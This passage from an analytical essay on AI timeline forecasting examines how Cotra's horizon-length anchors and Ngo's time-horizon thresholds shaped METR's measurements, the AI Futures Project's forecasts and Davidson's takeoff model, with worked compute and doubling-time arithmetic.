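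Cotra's anchors describe training. The model in the coding example can do a day's work even though its training data points lasted less than a second on average. If anything, its success slightly supports her short-horizon hypothesis.

If we keep applying Alexander's inference, we also get the strange result that progress in AI raises the estimate of how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. Cotra's medium range ends at 1.7 weeks, or about 286 hours. If METR's horizon is now about 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will pass 286 hours in a little over ten months. If the economy still looks normal then, the same reasoning would rule out the medium range as well, leaving only the long-horizon hypothesis. Cotra's median estimate would have risen from $10^{31}$ FLOP to $3 \times 10^{34}$ and then to $10^{38}$.

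There is a better argument for Alexander's conclusion. He notes that METR's trend became steeper around 2024, when developers began to let models reason for longer before answering. Developers also used more reinforcement learning on whole problems, which gives feedback only at the end. If models could do day-long projects only because of that longer practice, short data points alone were not enough. METR's tests can't show whether the longer practice was necessary. That would require comparing models that had the same amount of compute but different shares of long practice, as Men and colleagues did in their small crafting worlds.

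Even with strong evidence that some long practice is necessary, the average might still fall within Cotra's short range, as the coding example shows. It would count against the hypothesis itself if, for example, developers trained a model mostly on short data points with far more than $10^{31}$ FLOP, after allowing for better algorithms, and it still could not do the work required of a transformative model.

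METR's newer tasks may be more informative than its headline number about whether fast feedback is enough for training. Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Cotra's case for long horizons rests on abilities like this, which developers can judge only after a long wait. If AI continues to improve at checkable tasks while its research judgement stays poor, that would be some evidence that fast feedback is not enough. It would not be conclusive, because nobody has a reliable automatic way to score research directions, and that would hold back training even if results came quickly.

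## What later forecasts took from the two ideas

The best evidence that Cotra and Ngo influenced later forecasts is what the forecasters wrote about their own sources, since a forecaster could use the word "horizon" without drawing on either of them.

### Who credited whom

Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo, and also say that Joseph Carlsmith and Cotra discussed similar concepts. Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy was about how much computing power it takes to match the human brain. That question bears on $F$ in Cotra's formula, the computation a model does in each subjective second, not on the horizon $H$. In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues attribute the biological anchors framework to both Carlsmith and Cotra, and describe effective horizon length as a property of the tasks that AI would need to do, which is how Shah had wanted to define it in 2020.

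Some of the influence came through personal contact. Cotra, Karnofsky and Newman commented on drafts of METR's paper, and so did Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project. Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the paper, helped the AI Futures Project with its own forecast.

Kwa and colleagues adapted METR's statistics from item response theory, which psychologists use to predict whether a person will answer a test question correctly, given the person's ability and the question's difficulty. They kept the theory's curve but replaced difficulty with the time people take to do a task, a unit of measurement METR took from Ngo.

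The AI Futures Project calls Cotra's report the first discussion of horizons it knows of but, like METR, names Ngo as the nearer ancestor.

### One month as the target

Kwa and colleagues wanted to estimate when AI might produce large economic value, or do catastrophic harm, without human help. They chose a time horizon of one month as the threshold for two reasons. The first was Ngo's list of tasks, which they took to imply that a one-month AGI would necessarily outdo people at writing large software applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. The second was that new employees start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn about a project as they do.

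Ngo had not specified how many hours count as a month. METR used 167, because people cannot work around the clock. A calendar month has about 730 hours, and at a doubling time of seven months, AI would take another 15 months to go from 167-hour tasks to 730-hour tasks.

Kwa and colleagues warned that a one-month horizon on software tasks is not one-month AGI, since they tested only software and research. They thought such a system might still be capable of much else, because AI's abilities in different areas had tended to improve together. But the warning weakens their first reason for choosing a month. Ngo's one-month AGI is powerful because it beats experts at most of what they can do in a month, and a system that can only write software for a month does not meet that condition. Their second reason is weaker too, because METR designed its tasks to need little background knowledge. An AI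 could reach a one-month horizon on them without showing that it can learn what a new employee learns.

One month is a round number with a plausible rationale. Extrapolating METR's trend gave a central estimate of mid-2029 for reaching a one-month horizon, or about 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued.

Other forecasters adopted the threshold but changed the type of task or the required reliability. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 post, kept the 167 hours but specified "low-context" software work, and expected AI to reach that threshold by the end of 2027 at the recent rate of progress. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used one-month tasks at 80 percent reliability, and estimated that AI would reach this level in four years with a doubling time of 170 days. It suggested that automation might then start to speed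 up AI research substantially. Horizons at 80 percent reliability are about one-fifth as long as those at 50 percent, so requiring the higher reliability delays the forecast date by a little over a year.

The choice of tasks matters even more. According to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50 percent horizon in 2026 was around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a ratio of about 4. At a ratio of 20, an AI with a horizon of eight hours and twenty minutes on METR's tasks has a horizon of one working month on the easy-to-check tasks.

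### Both ideas in one forecast

The AI Futures Project used Cotra's idea to explain why AIs have time horizons on METR's graph when people do not appear to have them. A good programmer can write both short and long programs, and a poor one can write neither. People usually do better on a hard task when they work on it for longer, whereas an AI's score levels off once the task is beyond its horizon.

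Its explanation is that AI gets nearly all its practice on tasks with very quick feedback, whereas by adulthood a person has practised over many lengths of time, through school projects, friendships and video games. A company could give an AI more games than any person plays, but AI needs far more examples to learn from than a person does. If each game takes ten hours, a billion games take ten billion hours. People also inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years in which their ancestors had to find mates and avoid predators.

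Cotra had used the same facts about evolution to argue that training a transformative model might require very long data points. The AI Futures Project used them to explain why the AI of 2025 failed at long tasks. If this explanation is right, horizons should grow when developers add longer practice tasks. The steeper trend since 2024 fits this, though longer reasoning might also account for it.

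To forecast dates, the AI Futures Project used a threshold like Ngo's. It wanted to know when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to program at least as well as the best people, because it expected rapid self-improvement to start then. It asked forecasters what horizon such an AI would need, rather than fixing the threshold at a month. One forecaster gave an average of six weeks, with an 80 percent interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours (two years of work). If the horizon doubles every seven months, it takes more than four and a half years to grow from 16 hours to 4,000.

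Lifland's range extended to 1,200 years because he thought METR's tasks might be so much easier than real work that an AI would need a horizon that long on them before it could do a few months of a programmer's job. Ngo's scale stops at one year because longer projects can be divided up, so a threshold of 1,200 years doesn't mean what a horizon meant to Ngo, and instead converts between performance on a benchmark and the ability to do a job.

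The medians for a superhuman coder were October 2027 for Jurkovic, December 2028 for Lifland and January 2032 for the forecasting company FutureSearch.

### Horizons that become infinite

These dates depend partly on whether the doubling time stays constant. The AI Futures Project argued that it should shrink. People manage long projects with general skills such as planning, remembering and dividing the work into stages. Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook over twenty years by working on one stage at a time. An AI needs many new skills to get from one-second tasks to one-day tasks, which multiplies the horizon by about 100,000. It may need hardly any to get from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, which multiplies the horizon by the same amount.

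Kwa and colleagues also point out that, by their definition, an AI has an infinite 50 percent horizon if it has at least a 50 percent chance of success at every task human experts can do, however long. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point for anyone to build such an AI.

This does not tell a forecaster when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and small differences matter a great deal. Suppose the horizon is one hour, the next doubling takes seven months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is

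$$7 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{7}{1 - 0.9} = 70 \text{ months}$$

so the horizon becomes infinite in less than six years. With a constant doubling time, it would be 1,024 hours by then, or about six months of full-time work. If each doubling takes only 5 percent less time than the last, infinity is 140 months away instead of 70. A few years of noisy data can't distinguish these cases well. The AI Futures Project treated acceleration as one possibility among several, and also allowed for progress to slow as the easier improvements ran out.

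### What came before the graph

The AI Futures Project's forecast did not originate with METR's graph, although the graph features prominently in the group's explanation. A member of the group told a reader that they had formed their views, and mostly finished writing *AI 2027*, before METR published the graph.

Kokotajlo says his work builds on Cotra's. Some years earlier, he had gone through the spreadsheet that accompanied her report, changed each number to what he thought was right, and got a median of about 2030. One critic found this way of assigning credit strange. Another asked why anyone should trust a framework that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, since this suggests that people choose the date first and the numbers afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions.

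Both sides may be right, because a model can shape a person's thinking without supplying any of the evidence. If Kokotajlo remembers correctly, Cotra influenced *AI 2027* more than its published method suggests. That method uses thresholds in Ngo's style, but Kokotajlo had arrived at an early date by revising Cotra's numbers.

The AI Futures Project's next model combined the two ideas again. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes the model's first milestone as an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model used METR's horizons to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computation and how efficiently the algorithms use it. As in Cotra's report, a horizon determined the compute requirement,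 but the horizon was METR's instead of hers.

The mid-2026 revision also used evidence about how much AI speeds up people's work and about AI companies' revenue. The group's dates moved slightly earlier, and it felt somewhat more confident in them. Relying less on one measure makes sense because METR's horizon measurements had become unreliable above 16 hours by then.

### Cotra lowers the bar

Cotra revised her forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022). Her median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2040, and her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from 15 to 35 percent.

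In 2020, Cotra's case for long horizons rested on the claim that a transformative model must learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Two years later, she had seen little evidence that training such a model would be cheaper than she had thought. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games from about two hours of experience each, but Cotra thought it had spent that time learning facts a person would notice within a minute, such as which way the paddle moves. She said a better sign would be a model that had trained on many video games and could then learn an unfamiliar one in a few hours.

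She had imagined that the first transformative models would have to do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems would soon develop better ones that could automate the rest of science.

AI research also seemed unusually easy for models to learn from quick feedback. Developers could train them on public code, companies' private code and even recordings of engineers' keystrokes. A program shows most of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and trial and error behind the experiment. Models that learned inefficiently from short data points might therefore speed up AI research first, and efficient learners could come later.

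Cotra also gave significant weight to a horizon of about one subjective second, like that of a language model. Her original short-horizon range was centred on 32 seconds, so this change reduces the median compute for a model of the same size from $10^{31}$ to about $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. In her scenario, developers could still add reinforcement learning to next-word prediction, as long as it needed far less data. Kokotajlo had made much the same objection to her 2020 report, and she thanked him and the researcher Carl Shulman for discussing what short-horizon training could look like.

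One of her readers doubted that a system trained this way could do more than make small adjustments to existing methods, and asked how it would invent a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. If that invention turns out to be necessary, her original argument for long horizons applies again. Another reader pointed out that AI research is limited by computing power for experiments as well as by labour, so automating the labour might not speed it up many times over. In 2025, AI sped up AI research less than the AI Futures Project had predicted, which gives these doubts some support.

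### Davidson's gap

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Cotra had asked when developers could afford to train a transformative model. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

He measured this distance in effective compute and called it the effective FLOP gap. Horizon length was one of his sources of evidence for the gap's size. If models that train on ten-second data points can do 20 percent of tasks, but the rest require month-long data points, then the gap should be more than five orders of magnitude, because a month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds. He credited this argument to Cotra's framework.

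Davidson weighed the result against other evidence. The differences in ability between animals with larger and smaller brains suggested a gap of only about two orders of magnitude, and the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggested about five. He settled on four but considered anything from one to eight possible. A forecaster convinced that the last tasks need month-long data points would have chosen a larger number.

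Horizon length also enters his model indirectly, through Cotra's probability distribution for the compute needed to train AGI. He raised that distribution by one order of magnitude because he was forecasting a more capable system, but he kept her weights on short, medium and long horizons. His main change was to lower from 10 to 4 percent the probability that AGI would need more compute than evolution.

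These two roles can have opposite effects on when AGI arrives. A long horizon raises the amount of compute that AGI needs, which delays it. But if only the hardest tasks need long horizons, the gap is also wide, so AI that can do many ordinary tasks arrives well before AGI. In Davidson's model, that AI then helps with research and earns money for larger training runs, so for a fixed AGI requirement, a wider gap brings AGI sooner.

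| Compute to train AGI with 2020 algorithms | Gap, in orders of magnitude | Date in Cotra's model | Date in Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{33}$ FLOP | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| $10^{36}$ FLOP | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| $10^{39}$ FLOP | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

A million-fold longer horizon would increase the requirement a million-fold, which delays the date by 19 years in Cotra's model and by 12 in Davidson's. Help from early AI systems offsets part of the delay.

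### Did the choice of horizon matter?

In his retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the horizon made little difference. He says AGI was about twelve orders of magnitude of compute away from the AI of 2020, and that the differences between horizons are small on that scale compared with algorithmic progress. He attributes Cotra's late date mainly to her estimate that algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200 percent. He says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold.

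The time it takes for effective compute to grow by a given multiple is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\log_{10}(\text{multiple})}{\log_{10}(\text{yearly growth})}$$

Cotra's median for long horizons is $10^7$ times her median for short ones. Closing that gap takes 12.6 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 6.8 years at 10.7-fold. The table shows the total wait for each of her medians, starting from Alexander's figure of roughly $10^{23}$ FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020.

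| Growth in effective compute per year | Short horizon, $10^{31}$ FLOP | Medium horizon, $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP | Long horizon, $10^{38}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 14 years | 21 years | 27 years |
| 10.7-fold | 8 years | 11 years | 15 years |

Correcting the growth rate brings the medium-horizon date forward by about nine and a half years. Assuming the short horizon instead of the long one brings the date forward by about seven to thirteen years. The growth rate and the choice of horizon matter about equally. At any constant growth rate, the long horizon takes nearly twice as long to reach as the short one.

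The correction to the growth rate also covers more than algorithms. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as Alexander reports from Epoch AI's data, then raising annual algorithmic progress from 30 to 200 percent cuts about six years from the time needed to gain twelve orders of magnitude. That is slightly less than the difference in time between the short and long horizons at the faster rate.

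The growth rates are uncertain. Alexander uses 3.6-fold a year both for the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected and for the real growth in physical compute alone. *Takeoff speeds update*, which reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's newer data, puts the growth in the original model at about 2.5-fold a year and the real growth at about 12-fold. The seven orders of magnitude would take 17.6 years at the first rate and 6.5 at the second.

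Assuming constant growth also simplifies Cotra's model. She expected spending to level off eventually, which would make each further order of magnitude take longer. But she expected more algorithmic progress for long horizons than for short ones, so the gap between the long-horizon and short-horizon medians shrank from seven orders of magnitude in 2020 to about four and a half by 2100.

Davidson's simulations avoid some of these simplifications. He ran them with a median requirement of about $10^{36}$ FLOP and again with $10^{31}$, Cotra's short-horizon median. The lower requirement moved the median date for AI that can readily automate all cognitive tasks from 2043 to 2034. Alexander reports that putting Epoch AI's growth figures into the same model moves the date from 2043 to 2030. The growth rates mattered somewhat more, but the requirement still made a substantial difference.

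Alexander argues more convincingly that keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis would barely change Cotra's forecast, because the extremes cancel out. She gave a combined probability of 35 percent to the hypotheses with lower medians than the medium one, and another 35 percent to those with higher medians together with the possibility that no estimate was high enough. The middle of her distribution therefore falls near the middle of the medium hypothesis. But this balance results from how she divided her probabilities, so it does not help a forecaster decide between short and long horizons.

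Kwa and colleagues made a related calculation for their own trend, which shows where Alexander's intuition holds. Going from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 to one month takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If the doubling time were twice as long, the trend would reach one month 4.8 years later. If o1's true horizon were half as long, it would reach one month only 0.6 years later. An error in the growth rate affects every doubling, while a one-off error of a factor of two adds or removes only one. But Cotra's short and long horizons differ by a factor of ten million in compute, which is 23 doublings.

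Cotra's revisions are further evidence that horizons mattered. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten noted that her 2022 update lists about five changes that brought her date forward, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. Cotra ranked them roughly by importance, and the first three all favoured shorter horizons. A reader of the update had asked whether algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year instead of every two and a half years. Davidson kept the slower rate in 2023, which he called conservative, and estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

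Cotra's late date therefore does not show that she chose the wrong horizon. Alexander's growth figures also imply that it is too early to test the short-horizon hypothesis. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020, the largest training runs at the end of 2026 use about $5 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP by 2020 standards. That is a twentieth of the short-horizon median, and training runs would reach the median in early 2028.
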